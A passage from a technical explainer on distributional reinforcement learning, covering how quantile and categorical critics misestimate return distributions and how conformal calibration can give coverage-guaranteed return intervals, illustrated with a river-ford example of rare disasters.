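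Deep networks add another source of error. Zhang and colleagues note that the smoothed quantile loss used in practice can make the learned distribution collapse towards its mean, losing the tail. They propose shifting the training target for the quantile at level τ by an amount such as ε(2τ − 1), which lowers the bottom quantiles and raises the top ones without changing the mean. The shift improved scores in navigation and Atari games. Because it is the same in every state, it cannot show which states are actually risky.

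*Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows a categorical critic overestimating the variance in a chain of states. In a similar chain, *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026) finds that a learned distribution can collapse while its mean stays about as good as the means from methods that fit the distribution well.

These errors cannot fully explain Prasad's results, because categorical critics also predicted false trade-offs and do not have the quantile critic's fixed-point problem. He suggests the cause is that all three critics learn from bootstrapped targets while the policy changes and a neural network approximates the distributions. However, the quantile critic in the corridor also learned this way and was almost always right, so the cause probably depends on the game as well.

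### Conformal intervals for returns

Conformal calibration, which CEQR-DQN builds into its training loss, can also correct a critic after training. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, do this for a fixed policy:

1. Train a quantile critic on one part of the data and keep the rest for calibration.
2. For each calibration state, add up the next k observed rewards, then complete the return with a sample from the critic's distribution at the state reached.
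3. Measure how far each of these returns lies from the critic's mean.
4. For a 90% interval, find the distance that covers 90% of the calibration returns, and add it to and subtract it from the mean for a new state.

The calibration data may not resemble the states and actions the agent will meet, so the method samples the data with weights that correct for the difference, repeats the procedure and combines the resulting intervals.

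For a 90% interval, Gan and colleagues prove that, with enough calibration data, the coverage is at least

0.9 − ½ × (average error in the weights) − √(2Lγᵏ W₁)

where W₁ is the critic's expected largest Wasserstein error over the states, and L is the highest density the return distribution can have. Suppose the weights are exact, γ is 0.8 and W₁ is 0.5, and L is 0.1, as for a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4. The guaranteed coverage is then about 62% for k = 1 and 72% for k = 5. A larger k relies less on the critic, but it makes the intervals wider and the weights harder to estimate.

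The proof assumes a bounded density, which excludes returns that take only a few distinct values, as in the ford example. If the data were recorded under a different policy, that policy must also have had at least some minimum probability of taking every action in every state. Data that never include a ford crossing do not meet this condition.

In two simulated problems, the calibrated intervals covered close to 90% of the returns, whether or not the policy matched the recorded one. Intervals taken directly from the quantile critic covered too few returns. This is good evidence that calibration can correct a critic's overall errors, but both problems had smooth rewards and no rare disasters.

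As with CEQR-DQN, 90% coverage provides little information about rare disasters, and here the completed returns can also leave them out. With k = 1, the calibration return for the drive to the riverbank is the observed reward of 1 plus 0.9 times a sample from the critic's distribution for the ford. If the critic puts all its probability on +1, this return is always 1.9, even if some of the recorded crossings ended in disaster.

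A 99.5% interval for the crossing itself must include −100. Because the method measures absolute distance from a mean of +1, the interval would also extend up to +102, a return that never occurs at the ford. A standard conformal interval at this level needs at least 199 calibration returns, and there is about a 14% chance that 199 crossings include no disaster.
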